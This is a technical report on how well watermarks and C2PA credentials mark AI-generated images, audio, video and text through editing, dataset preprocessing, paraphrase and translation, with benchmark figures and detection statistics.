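| Images | JPEG at quality 75 | TrustMark-Q 100%, WAM 99.4%, PixelSeal 98.8% |
| Images | Crop that keeps half of each side | WAM 96.4%, PixelSeal 82.6%, TrustMark-Q 51.0% |
| Audio | MP3 at 128 kb/s | WavMark 100%, both AudioSeal models 99.7% |
| Audio | Resampling to 8 kHz and back | AudioSeal base model 99.9%, streaming model 50.5% |
| Video | H.264 compression at a common setting | Video Seal 100%, PixelSeal 99.9%, both at double their default strength |

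All the image watermarks that met the researchers' minimum standard survived shrinking to half size, blur and changes in brightness, but they differed in how well they survived cropping. WAM, which looks for the mark pixel by pixel, lost little accuracy, whereas TrustMark was already close to chance when the crop kept 70% of each side.

An identifier recovered with most of its bits correct can still fail an exact lookup. After JPEG compression, every PixelSeal image passed the test against the expected identifier, but only 31.8% had all 256 bits right. TrustMark's error correction recovered the complete identifier from every image. If an image of unknown origin has only been compressed, a repository can therefore look up its TrustMark identifier directly, but must search for the closest match to a PixelSeal identifier.

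At their default strength, Video Seal and PixelSeal both fell below the required 95% on one of the six video clips. Doubling the strength fixed this, but raising Video Seal's strength further made it less reliable, because compression damages strong patterns too. Two machines also converted the colours of the same video differently, which changed up to 2 of the 256 decoded bits.

The researchers also ran a harder test of watermarks and fingerprints together, with changes such as rotations, screenshots and text overlays. TrustMark recovered its identifier from 62% of the altered images, a fingerprint made with the vision model DINOv2 identified 61%, and at least one of the two methods worked for 69%. For audio, AudioSeal recovered its identifier from 24% of the copies, and the fingerprint Chromaprint identified 67%. Video Seal matched its expected identifier in 92% of the altered clips, and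 fingerprints identified almost no additional clips.

These averages depend on which alterations the researchers chose. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines durability as the probability that a signal detectable before distribution can still be recovered after the transformations it actually undergoes. Far more than 62% of TrustMark's identifiers would survive on a site that only compresses uploads, and far fewer in an app whose users mainly share screenshots.

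*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev et al., 2026), a larger comparison, tested 32 image watermarking methods on 2,000 images and found similar results. Many modern methods tolerate moderate JPEG compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. Rotation by anything other than a right angle defeats many otherwise robust watermarks because the decoder reads each part of the pattern from the wrong place. Some methods avoid this by detecting and correcting the misalignment in a separate step. Deliberate removal succeeds against many methods.

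### Editing with a generative model

People increasingly edit pictures by describing the change they want to a generative model, which damages most watermarks more than compression does. JPEG compression discards fine detail, but each region of the result still comes from the same region of the marked picture, so a pattern spread over many pixels weakens without disappearing. A model that regenerates a picture draws new pixels that preserve what the picture shows, but it need not reproduce a faint pattern that depicts nothing. Abud and colleagues found that new content largely replaces the watermark in such cases.

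Watermarks placed in the generator's initial noise held up much better in the tests. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, turn random noise into a picture step by step. To find the mark, the detector works backwards from the finished picture to estimate the initial noise. These marks may survive better because the noise influences the whole composition, and an edit keeps much of that composition.

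In *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight methods of this type with five editing systems, each at four strengths. They made five kinds of edit for each of 100 image captions, such as swapping an object, changing the style or replacing the background. They ran the detectors directly after the edit, and again after each of seven further distortions, including blur and JPEG compression. The ranges below cover the five editors at their main settings.

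| Watermark | Detected after the edit | Detected after a further distortion (average of seven) | Measured false-positive rate (target: 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% | 1.7% |
| ZoDiac | 98.6–100% | 82–91% | 2.0% |
| PRC | 99.4–100% | 80–93% | 3.4% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% | 2.7% |
| HSQR | 100% | 99.1–99.7% | 2.8% |
| TAG-WM | 100% | 99.7–99.9% | 0.8% |
| T2SMark | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 1.0% |
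| Gaussian Shading | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | Not measured |

A single edit substantially weakened only Tree-Ring. After five successive edits with one of the systems, its detection rate had fallen from 98% to 6%, while five of the other methods still had detection rates of 100%. For four of those five, however, the scores of marked and unmarked pictures had moved closer together, so the signal was weakening even though the detection rate had not dropped.

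The false-positive rates exceeded the target for five methods because Lee and Cho had set the thresholds with only 100 unmarked images. The top 1% of 100 scores is a single image, so the threshold depended on which images happened to be in the sample. When they used 600 images instead, the detection rates for edited and distorted pictures fell by at most about four percentage points, and the ranking hardly changed. But none of these unmarked images had been edited, so it is still unknown how often the detectors flag unmarked pictures that a generative model has edited. A web crawl will contain many such pictures.

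Gaussian Shading sets its detection threshold by treating each bit read from an unmarked image as a coin flip. Requiring 147 of 256 bits to match gives a false-positive rate of about 1.03%. With a stricter threshold, designed for one false positive per million unmarked images, it still detected at least 99% of marked images, averaged over the edits and distortions. A filter for billions of images needs a false-positive rate that low.

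These results come from eight research methods, most of which require control over the generator. They do not cover marks that an encoder adds to a finished picture, which Abud and colleagues found especially vulnerable to regeneration. One of the five systems also made only mild edits to the pictures.

### When the credential and the watermark disagree

A picture can have a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated and a valid credential that lists only a human edit. Nemecek, He and colleagues produced 500 such pictures for *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, added a PixelSeal watermark, and signed a manifest that recorded an edit in a photo program and left out the field for AI origin. C2PA's public verification site described the test picture as human-edited and did not mention AI.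 Its only warning was about the researchers' home-made certificate.

This can happen without anyone breaking the cryptography or intending to deceive. For example, a platform may remove the manifest from an AI-generated picture, and someone may then download the picture, adjust the colours and export it with a new credential. C2PA does not require the editing program to look for a watermark or to state that a model made the picture.

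Nemecek and colleagues propose flagging any image that has an AI watermark and a valid manifest without an AI declaration. Their procedure classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including images that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The score was perfect partly because the researchers had embedded a robust watermark themselves and knew which bits to expect. They also included no genuine photographs with valid credentials, which a filter would most need to avoid flagging.

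Interpreting a conflict between a watermark and a manifest starts with the strength of the watermark evidence, which depends on how many bits matched, how many identifiers they were compared against, and the measured false-positive rate. The next step is to check what the signer declared. A manifest that lists a colour correction is compatible with an AI watermark, since a person may have corrected an AI picture. A manifest that attributes the picture to a camera is harder to reconcile with one. Someone may have edited a real photograph with an AI tool that marks its output, copied a watermark onto it, or obtained a false camera signature, as in the Nikon case.

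Jia and colleagues advise against merging such signals into one score, because that would hide the disagreement. They also point out that evidence strong enough to justify reviewing a file more closely may be far too weak to support a public accusation. For a training set, a well-supported AI watermark is reason enough to set a picture aside even if its credential is valid, because a mistake would remove only one photograph. A newsroom would need the original file or an account of how the picture was made before calling a photographer's work fake.

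## Scraping and preprocessing a dataset without losing provenance

Scraping software usually discards a picture's credential as soon as it decodes the file, and text loses its page-level tags just as early. Watermarks remain in the pixels or words, but a developer can compare a picture's watermark with its credential only while both are available. Before decoding, the scraper holds the file exactly as the website served it, so the developer can still record the credential.

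### From a web address to a training image

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each team that uses one downloads the images itself. *img2dataset* (Beaumont, 2021) is a free program that does this. By default, it decodes each file, scales the image to fit a 256-pixel square, fills any gaps with white borders and saves a new JPEG at quality 95. This re-encoding removes the manifest, as it does on social media platforms.

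The program also writes a record for each picture with its address, caption, original and new dimensions, EXIF data and a SHA-256 hash of the file as downloaded. The documentation for version 1.47.0 doesn't mention C2PA, XMP or IPTC. EXIF data mostly describes the camera and its settings, whereas the IPTC Digital Source Type field normally sits in a separate XMP block. A picture labelled as AI-generated in both a C2PA manifest and the IPTC field can therefore enter the dataset without either label. By default, the program obeys an HTTP header for opting images out of use by AI developers, but that header doesn't indicate an image's origin.

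The address and the hash let someone download the file again later and confirm that it is the same one, but many files will have changed or disappeared by then. According to *img2dataset*'s documentation, websites slightly alter some images. *Hyperdimensional Cross-Modal Alignment of Frozen Language and Image Models* (2026) used the program on about 16 million addresses and ended up with roughly 13 million pictures, after dropping every address that failed on the first attempt or took longer than ten seconds.

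Later steps make it impossible to keep metadata in the file. FFCV, a library that packs datasets for fast loading, has a function that writes JPEGs from only a grid of pixels and a quality setting. The pipeline for *FineVision* (2025), an open dataset for models that process images and text, uses one EXIF field, orientation, to turn each picture the right way up, then converts every format to plain RGB colour.

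Some pipelines replace the pixels too. *There and Back Again* (2026) cropped about 99 million pictures to 256 × 256 pixels and ran each through a compression network, which turned its 196,608 colour values into 4,096 numbers, called latents. An ordinary watermark decoder needs a picture as input, so it can't read latents. They can be decoded back into a picture, but that picture is a reconstruction and may not contain the watermark. A developer who wants to test for watermarks should do so before this step.

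### From a web page to training text

The AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, an open corpus of web text, using the usual sequence of preprocessing steps for text. It took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and extracted the main text from the HTML. It then kept pages that a classifier identified as English, used quality rules to remove repetitive or junk-like pages, and compared short word sequences to find near-copies.

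Extraction removes page-level tags. According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, by Encypher, a company that helped write C2PA's text format, a web page can contain its manifest in a script element or link to one stored elsewhere. Both the script element and the link belong in the head of the HTML document, which browsers don't display, so an extractor drops them along with the menus. But FineWeb's records keep each page's address, the crawl date and the location of the archived original, so someone could go back and read the tags.

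C2PA also has a method for source code, Markdown and similar files, which puts a visible block of text in a comment or at the top of the file. The block contains either a web address for the manifest or the manifest itself in base64, which writes binary data as ordinary letters and digits. *FineVision*'s cleaning software removes long base64 strings as junk, so it would remove a manifest embedded this way.

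A watermark in word choice survives extraction because the extractor keeps the article's words in order, but any text it adds or omits affects how strong the evidence is. With the simplified watermark from the start of this report, 60% of the words in marked text score 1, compared with half in unmarked text. An 800-word marked article therefore scores about 480, with a p-value of roughly one in a hundred million. If the extractor also picks up 400 words of unmarked reader comments, the expected score is 680 out of 1,200, and the p-value rises to about two in a million.

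Splitting does more harm. Developers often split long documents to fit the length a model trains on or to make them easier to search. If software cuts the article into four pieces of 200 words, each piece has an expected score of 120, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. The pattern is lost only in the few words at each cut whose context is now in another piece. But a detector that allows only one false positive per million texts would flag the whole article about 82% of the time and each piece less than 3% of the time.

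A developer can reverse this loss by adding up the scores of all four pieces, if each piece still has the identifier of its source document.

### Text manifests made of invisible characters

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from December 2025, added a way to embed a manifest in plain text, which remains in the current version, 2.4 (C2PA, 2026). The method uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally tell software which form of the preceding character to display, such as the colour version of an emoji. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible byte value. The signing software converts each byte of the manifest into a selector and appends the selectors to the text, where they should survive copying and pasting.

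Variation selectors survive Unicode normalisation, which converts characters that have several encodings to a single form. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. Variation selectors have no alternative encoding, so the common forms, NFC and NFKC, leave them in place. The manifest can also remain valid after NFC. *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for the format, removes the invisible sequence and converts the text to NFC before computing the hash, because copied text may arrive in any form. NFKC can invalidate the manifest because it also changes some visible characters, such as turning a superscript 2 into an ordinary one, which changes the hash.

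Other cleaning is more destructive. Many programs delete invisible characters, as does NFKC_Casefold, a less common form of normalisation. *FineVision*'s software strips control characters and standardises quotation marks. Variation selectors aren't officially control characters, so a filter that removes only those would leave them in place, but changing a single quotation mark breaks the hard binding, just as resizing a picture does. Splitting a text leaves the manifest attached only to the last piece. Joining two signed articles gives the combined text two manifests, which Encypher's validator reports as an error.

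Developers also have a good reason to delete the sequence. An example manifest in C2PA's specification is 4,213 bytes long. In an 800-word article, its invisible characters would roughly double the character count, and the model would have to process thousands of meaningless tokens. If a quality filter counts the sequence as part of the last word, the average word length also roughly doubles, and the filter may reject the article.

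Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background note for Unicode's technical committee, argue that C2PA's method of embedding manifests in text uses valid characters in a way that violates Unicode's rules for variation selectors. They concede that the method is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text, which was the committee's objection to earlier proposals for hidden characters. C2PA treats the method as a last resort, for text that allows no other. That seems right for a training pipeline, since the manifest survives only if nobody has cleaned the text.

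### One image and one article, step by step

The table follows a square 1024-pixel AI image with a valid manifest and a TrustMark watermark, and an 800-word article with the simplified text watermark and a manifest link in the head of its page. Its entries apply to a pipeline that keeps no records beyond those described above. "Measured" means someone ran the step and tested for the signal; "documented" means the software's documentation describes the result.

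| Step | What remains of the image's signals | What remains of the article's signals |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Manifest and watermark, if the site serves the original file (inferred) | Manifest link and word pattern (inferred) |
| Decode the image; extract the text | Watermark (inferred) | Word pattern, *p* about one in 100 million (inferred) |
| Shrink to 512 pixels; normalise | Watermark (measured) | Word pattern, slightly weaker near any changed characters (inferred) |
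| Save as JPEG at quality 95; filter by language and quality | Watermark (measured at quality 75, which is harsher) | The same pattern if the article passes, nothing if it fails (inferred) |
| Remove duplicates | Watermark, unless the retained copy is badly cropped (inferred) | Word pattern, unless the retained copy is a rewritten one (inferred) |
| Pack the image; split the text | Watermark, plus the address and original file's hash in a separate record (watermark inferred, record documented) | Four pieces, each with *p* about 0.003 (inferred) |
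| Convert to latents; convert to tokens | Unknown | The same four pieces (inferred) |

The two measured cells come from Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark, which tested these steps one at a time and never put one image through the whole sequence. Halving the size is also milder than *img2dataset*'s default of 256 pixels, which would shrink this image to a quarter of its width.

The square shape also helps because many pipelines crop pictures to a square, which leaves this image intact but would remove a third of a 1536 × 1024 picture. TrustMark is not very robust to cropping, so this step is probably a bigger threat to it than shrinking or compression.

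### Keeping a record beside each sample

To preserve the manifest's declarations, a developer needs to read them before any other step and store them where later steps will not delete them.

1. **Hash the file as it arrives.** Store the hash with the web address and the date.
2. **Look for declarations.** In an image file, check for a manifest and for the IPTC field. In a web page, check the head of the HTML for a manifest link or script, and the text for the invisible sequence, before extraction.
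3. **Verify the manifest against the original bytes.** Record the verdict, the signer, the declared origin, and the name and version of the validator.
4. **Run any available watermark detectors** on the full-size picture or the whole article, and record the score as well as the verdict.
5. **Decode, resize or extract**, and give every resulting sample the identifier of the original. For text, also record each piece's position in the document.
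6. **Carry the records through deduplication and merging**, as described below.

A developer can use *img2dataset* for the first step if they turn off all re-encoding, so that the files stay in their original state. A second program can then verify and resize them. The manifest and the hash that the validator computed for the hard binding are worth saving along with the verdict, because they let a developer check the signature again after a certificate is revoked or a validator turns out to be faulty, even if the original picture is gone. The hash in *img2dataset*'s record can't replace the validator's hash, because it covers the whole file, whereas the hard binding leaves out the manifest.

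The record must also distinguish "checked, no manifest found" from "never checked". A blank field could mean either, and someone who merges two datasets can't tell which.

*Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) proposes storing the provenance record in the image's own metadata, because separate files often get lost. That works while people pass the files around unchanged, but the next program that decodes and re-encodes the image will remove the record, as FFCV's code would. A separate table is safer for a pipeline with many steps. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes one for an image generator's training set. The images stay unchanged in storage, and everything learned about them, including provenance, goes into a table that the team can extend without decoding the images again.

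A separate table works only if its identifiers match those in the dataset. NVIDIA's *Image-Text Pair Datasets*, a guide to its data-curation software, requires the same unique identifier in the JSON file packed with each picture and in the accompanying table. The software can quickly save an updated table without changing the packed files, but a training program that reads only the packed files will not use the update. Identifiers can also clash when datasets are merged. *img2dataset* numbers its samples by position, so two separate downloads will both contain a sample 000000000. The file's hash is a better identifier across datasets.

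Deduplication needs its own rule because it may discard the copy that carries the provenance evidence. Suppose a crawler finds an AI-generated image with a valid manifest on a news site, and a larger copy without one on a blog. A program that keeps the largest copy will discard the signed file. The developer should attach the signed file's record to the remaining copy and note that the record came from a near-duplicate, since two similar images may be different works.

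A developer can find failures by running a few dozen signed and watermarked files through the pipeline with the real data and counting how many still have a complete record after each step. If the count drops from 40 to 0 after a merge, the identifiers probably didn't match. If every file has a record but every verdict is "no manifest", the check is probably running after the re-encoding.

### What this costs

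Storage is the main expense if the developer keeps the original files. According to *img2dataset*'s documentation, an average web image takes about 130 kilobytes, and a 256-pixel JPEG at the default quality takes about 30. For 100 million images, the originals would therefore fill 13 terabytes and the resized copies 3. But a pipeline has to download the full files anyway, so instead of storing them it can check each one for provenance signals in memory, save the result, and discard the file. At 500 bytes per record, the results for 100 million images would fill about 50 gigabytes.

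Checking which files have a manifest is quick. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which trained an open model on images and text, scanned hundreds of millions of packed images in minutes by reading only the first few kilobytes of each to find its dimensions. A scan for manifests would need to go a little further into each file. In C2PA's example, the manifest starts at byte 9,960, and the program has to skip from block to block to find it.

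Verifying a manifest requires reading the whole file, but so few files have one that this adds little computation. If 0.22% of images had a manifest, as in IPTC's crawl of mainly news sites, a dataset of 100 million would include about 220,000 of them. At a tenth of a second each, verifying them would take one processor core about six hours. Watermark detection would take far more computation because it would have to run on all 100 million images, since an image without a manifest may still have a watermark in its pixels.

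Preserving manifests also creates a less obvious privacy risk, because the dataset keeps any names and locations in them. A developer who publishes the dataset could release only the verdict, the signer and the declared origin, and keep the rest private.

### Whether dataset builders keep such records

Audits of dataset documentation have mostly examined licences and sources, and they have found the documentation poor. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections. Its audit of more than 1,800 text datasets found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% and that the error rate for licences was over 50%.

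A licence is a single entry for a whole dataset, usually typed in by a person, so these figures don't directly predict how often software would lose a field it writes for every sample. But they do show that information tends to disappear when people copy, combine and republish datasets. Someone who takes over a dataset with a provenance column should therefore find out what a blank entry means and compare a sample of the records with the original files, if those still exist.

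## Detecting a text watermark after editing, paraphrase and translation

A text watermark can survive preprocessing, but people often change AI-generated text before they publish it. How much of the watermark a detector can still find depends on how the scheme chooses words, how long the text is and which words changed.

### How four schemes choose and score words

The main schemes all compute random-looking numbers from the key and the previous few tokens, and the detector recalculates these numbers from the finished text. The schemes differ in how they use the numbers.

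*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced green lists. The method uses pseudorandom numbers to place part of the vocabulary on a green list, which changes with the context, and slightly raises the probability of every token on it. The detector counts green tokens and calculates how likely that count would be by chance. The method is simple, but favoring green tokens can make the text worse.

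Gumbel-max, which goes back to Aaronson's 2022 proposal, avoids this bias. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a paper from Meta, explain the rule. Suppose the model gives token *v* a probability *p*ᵥ, and the key and context give it a number *R*ᵥ between 0 and 1. The software selects the token with the largest value of

*R*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ).

If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, the one with the larger *R* wins. If "grey" has a probability of 90% and "overcast" 10%, "grey" wins even with an *R* of 0.5 against 0.8, because 0.5^(1/0.9) is about 0.46 and 0.8^10 is about 0.11. Averaged over random keys, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. For a text of *T* tokens, the detector looks up the *R* of each token and adds up

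*S* = −ln(1 − *R*₁) − ln(1 − *R*₂) − … − ln(1 − *R*_T).

In unmarked text each term averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1, so the total is about *T*, give or take √*T*. In marked text the chosen tokens tend to have a high *R*, which raises the total. Gumbel-max always produces the same answer from the same prompt and key, so TextSeal, Meta's variant, switches at random between two keys to restore some variety.

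SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. In principle, the software draws many candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats, and pairs them off. The key and context give each candidate a value of 0 or 1, the higher value wins, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners meet in the next round with new values, until one is left. Ten rounds, the number Sander and colleagues used in their tests, would require 1,024 candidates, so the software instead calculates how each round changes the probabilities. One detector averages the values of the tokens in the text. Another learns from examples how to score them, and *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the one used in practice.

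OpenAI's textGrain limits how strongly the key can influence each choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, restate the procedure from OpenAI's technical report:

1. The key and context sort the vocabulary into groups and fill a table with random scores, with one row per group and several columns.
2. The software selects one column at random.
3. It shifts probability towards the groups that score high in that column, but only as far as an "entropy budget" allows. The budget caps how much of the model's freedom of choice the watermark may use up.
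4. It draws the next token at random from the adjusted probabilities.

The adjustments cancel out over all the columns, so each token keeps its original probability on average. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, gave a simplified example in an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, half the keys might give "warm" a 70% chance and the other half 30%. With any one key, the model can still choose either word. The detector converts the score of each token's group to a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the same logarithms as for Gumbel-max.

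### Why facts and code carry little evidence

Researchers use entropy to measure the freedom of choice that a watermark needs. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For Gumbel-max, the average score per token is easy to calculate:

| The model's choice | Average score of a marked token (unmarked: 1) |
|---|---|
| Only one possible token | 1 |
| Two tokens, with probabilities of 99% and 1% | 1.05 |
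| Two equally likely tokens | 1.5 |
| Ten equally likely tokens | 2.9 |

To give equally strong evidence of a watermark, a text made up entirely of 99-to-1 choices between two words would need about a hundred times as many tokens as one made up of even choices. Dates, names, formulas and most program code consist largely of near-certain tokens. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes low-entropy tasks such as coding as particularly challenging for watermarks. Anthropic notes that comments in code leave more room for a watermark than the code itself. If Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a person's text, the watermark can affect only the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected.

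A detector can partly compensate by giving more weight to tokens where the model had several plausible options. The detector doesn't have the original probabilities, but another language model can estimate them. When Sander and colleagues tested this with TextSeal, the median p-value for marked text was about one in 63,000 without weighting. Weighting with a compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model lowered it to about one in 1.6 million, and weighting with the 27-billion-parameter model that had written the text lowered it to about one in 160 million. The small model needed 1.4 gigabytes of memory and the large one 50, a difference that matters when scanning a whole web crawl.

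A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text because its contribution to the total score grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. If marked tokens score on average *e* single-token standard deviations more than unmarked ones, a text of *T* marked tokens scores about *e*√*T* standard deviations above the unmarked average. Doubling the length therefore multiplies this distance by about 1.4.

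OpenAI's results for textGrain show this effect. Rijo reports that, for writing about psychology, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. (According to Dao and colleagues, the actual false-positive rate can be higher with some keys.) If scores followed a bell curve with the same spread for marked and unmarked text, doubling the length would have raised detection from 80% to 98%. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the model had less choice in some passages, so those remain hard to detect even at 400 tokens. Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower".

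### What scattered edits do to the score

Replacing one token damages more than one score. The new token was not chosen with the key, and it changes the context for the next few tokens. The detector then calculates the wrong random numbers for those tokens, even though they are unchanged.

Suppose a detector finds 80% of marked passages at a false-positive rate of 1%. If passage scores follow a bell curve, that false-positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the unmarked average. For 80% of marked passages to exceed the threshold, their average must be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, or about 3.17 above the unmarked average. Suppose also that each token's score depends on that token and the two before it, and that someone replaces a random 25% of the tokens. A token keeps its score only if all three tokens are unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75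 × 0.75, or 42%. The average for marked passages falls from 3.17 to 1.34 standard deviations, and the detector finds only about 16% of them.

A wider context makes the mark more fragile. If each score depends on the three preceding tokens, 32% of the scores survive and detection falls to about 9%. With no context, 75% survive and detection is about 52%. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) uses no context, only one fixed grouping of the vocabulary. But a fixed grouping favours the same words everywhere, so someone with enough of the model's output could work out which ones.

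The calculation assumes that:

- scores follow a bell curve whose spread doesn't change with the editing
- the edits fall at random and independently of one another
- every token carries the same amount of evidence
- a damaged score is no higher on average than one from unmarked text
- the length of the passage stays the same

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If an editor rewrites one continuous quarter of the passage, nearly 75% of the scores survive, because the edit breaks the context only at its edge. Detection then falls to about 52% instead of 16%. A developer therefore can't infer the damage from the share of changed words alone.

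### OpenAI's test with synonyms

樊 reports that in OpenAI's test of textGrain on 400-token texts, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. The 16% calculated above starts from an 80% baseline for 200-token passages, so it isn't directly comparable with the 17%. The table repeats the calculation from OpenAI's 92% baseline.

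| Each score depends on | Calculated detection, 10% changed | Calculated detection, 25% changed |
|---|---|---|
| The token alone | 85% | 68% |
| The token and the one before it | 76% | 41% |
| The token and the two before it | 65% | 23% |
| The token and the three before it | 55% | 13% |
| **OpenAI's measurement for textGrain** | **66%** | **17%** |

The measurements come closest to the results for a context of two or three preceding tokens, but they don't establish how many textGrain uses. Synonym swaps tend to hit words for which the model also had alternatives, and those words carry the most evidence of the watermark. A narrower context combined with this extra damage could produce similar figures. Words made up of several tokens and variation between passages also affect the results.

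The table makes it plausible that broken contexts explain most of the loss. If each swap had removed only the swapped token's score, detection should have stayed near 68% after a quarter of the words changed.

Newer schemes do better on unedited text. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, presents a new detector and a distortion-free watermark based on Gumbel-max. At 256 tokens and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 91–95% of watermarked answers, more than Mistral measured for SynthID-Text, textGrain and a version of TextSeal. It also found more of TextSeal's watermarked texts than TextSeal's detector did, so better scoring can improve detection without changing the text.

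Detection can be high on unedited text and still fall sharply after editing. If Mistral's scores depended on two preceding tokens and someone replaced a random quarter of the text, the same calculation would give a detection rate of only 11–14%. Much of the reason the rate is so low is the stricter false-positive limit. At a limit of 1%, the rate for the same edited texts would be about 32–37%.

### How much of the mark a detector needs

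Once editing leaves too few of the keyed choices in place, no statistical test can reliably distinguish the text from unmarked text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee calculated where this limit lies for textGrain and Gumbel-max when edits replace an unknown share of the tokens. If *Δ* is the probability that the model gives to all tokens other than its favourite, the number of surviving marked tokens in a text of *n* tokens has to grow roughly like

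√*n* / *Δ* for textGrain, and √(*n* / *Δ*) for Gumbel-max.

In a 10,000-token text where the most likely token typically has a probability of 90%, *Δ* is 0.1, and the formulas give about 1,000 surviving tokens for textGrain and 300 for Gumbel-max. The formulas omit constant factors, so the actual numbers could be several times higher or lower. The difference between the two is largest for predictable text, which was already hard to mark, and mostly disappears when the model has many plausible next tokens.

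Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss of detectability to textGrain's small, fixed number of columns. The randomness that textGrain preserves can't be the whole reason, because they constructed a toy watermark that preserves the same amount and remains detectable where textGrain does not. More columns would make the watermark easier to detect in predictable text, up to a point, but each token would take more computation to generate. OpenAI's simple sum of scores would also no longer be good enough, so they propose a detector that can use the additional evidence.

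OpenAI says in Rijo's report that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text. This is compatible with the theoretical result because OpenAI tested real text with particular settings, whereas the theory describes what happens as texts become very long and the surviving share of the mark becomes very small.

### Paraphrase and translation

A paraphrase usually keeps some stretches of the original wording, such as names, technical terms and stock phrases, and every stretch longer than the watermark's context still contributes some undamaged scores. A 2023 follow-up study by the group that introduced green lists tested marked text that people and language models had rewritten. After strong human paraphrasing, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

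Under the bell-curve model, extra length can make up for rewriting. If a share *s* of the scores survives, the text has to be 1/*s*² times as long to provide equally strong evidence. With 42% surviving, a 200-token passage would need about 1,100 tokens to return to 80% detection. If a thorough paraphrase leaves only 10%, the passage would need 20,000 tokens, far more than most web pages contain.

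Claims that a watermark "survives paraphrase" therefore mean little without the length of the text and a measure of how much the wording changed. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported that SynthID-Text was robust to slight changes and paraphrase but less reliable after rewriting or translation. Anthropic, which uses a version of the same method, says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely but that replacing every word will. According to Rijo's account of OpenAI's 2026 results, the textGrain pattern mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text.

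A watermark in word choice is less likely to survive translation than paraphrase because translation replaces nearly every token. A few names and numbers may stay the same, but the words around them change. Translating the text back into the original language can restore some common phrases, but the second translator has no record of which of several suitable words the original model chose. The EU's Code of Practice calls for marks to withstand cycles of translation only where technically feasible, and this is mostly infeasible for word-choice marks.

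If someone has Claude translate an English ChatGPT article into French, the text will largely lose textGrain's pattern and gain the mark Claude's translations carry. The same applies when Claude rewrites the article in English. Someone with access only to OpenAI's detector will probably find nothing, even though AI models wrote and translated the whole text.

Results for English also don't necessarily apply to other languages. Li told 樊 that textGrain's method should work in any language, but that settings tuned for English, including the entropy budget, must be retuned for Chinese. A multilingual dataset therefore needs a separate detection rate for each language.

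### Marked passages in a longer document

Many documents contain unedited AI-generated paragraphs surrounded by a person's own writing. A watermark in those paragraphs remains intact, but a test of the whole document also includes random variation from the human-written text.

Sander and colleagues placed one marked answer of 400 tokens inside unmarked Wikipedia text. They had generated the answers with settings that give the model more choice of next token, which strengthens the mark. Tests of the whole document no longer reached a p-value of 0.01 once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens, ten times the length of the marked answer.

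TextSeal's detector also searches for the passage. It scores windows of 50 tokens, then 100, 200 and so on, each overlapping the previous one by half. A 12,000-token document has about 960 windows, and some will score high by chance. The software therefore multiplies the best window's p-value by the number of windows, then by 3 because it reports the best of three tests: the whole document, one window, and a combination of up to five passages. In this document, a single window needs a p-value below about 3.5 in a million to reach a final p-value of 0.01.

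Even after these corrections, the search found the 400-token marked passage, 3.3% of the 12,000-token document, with a p-value below one in 10,000.

When Sander and colleagues split the 400-token passage into equal pieces and scattered them through an 8,000-token document, the search still worked with two or three pieces but not with five of about 80 tokens each. Splitting didn't affect the whole-document test, which had already failed at that document length. So the search is useful for an article with a few generated paragraphs, but much less useful for one with single generated sentences throughout.

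Once TextSeal's detector finds that a document contains watermarked text, it can estimate where each marked passage begins and ends. A dataset builder could then remove the generated paragraphs and keep the rest. The boundaries are less certain than the result for the whole document because the software omits the corrections for multiple tests when it estimates them.

### What watermarks based on meaning gain and cost

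Semantic watermarks try to avoid broken contexts by deriving the pattern from meaning instead of exact tokens. A separate neural network, called an encoder, converts a sentence or the preceding text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The key then determines which choices the watermark favours for each range of numbers. Replacing "big" with "large" hardly changes the numbers, so the detector can still compute the right pattern. If the encoder also gives translations similar numbers to their originals, some of the watermark could survive translation.

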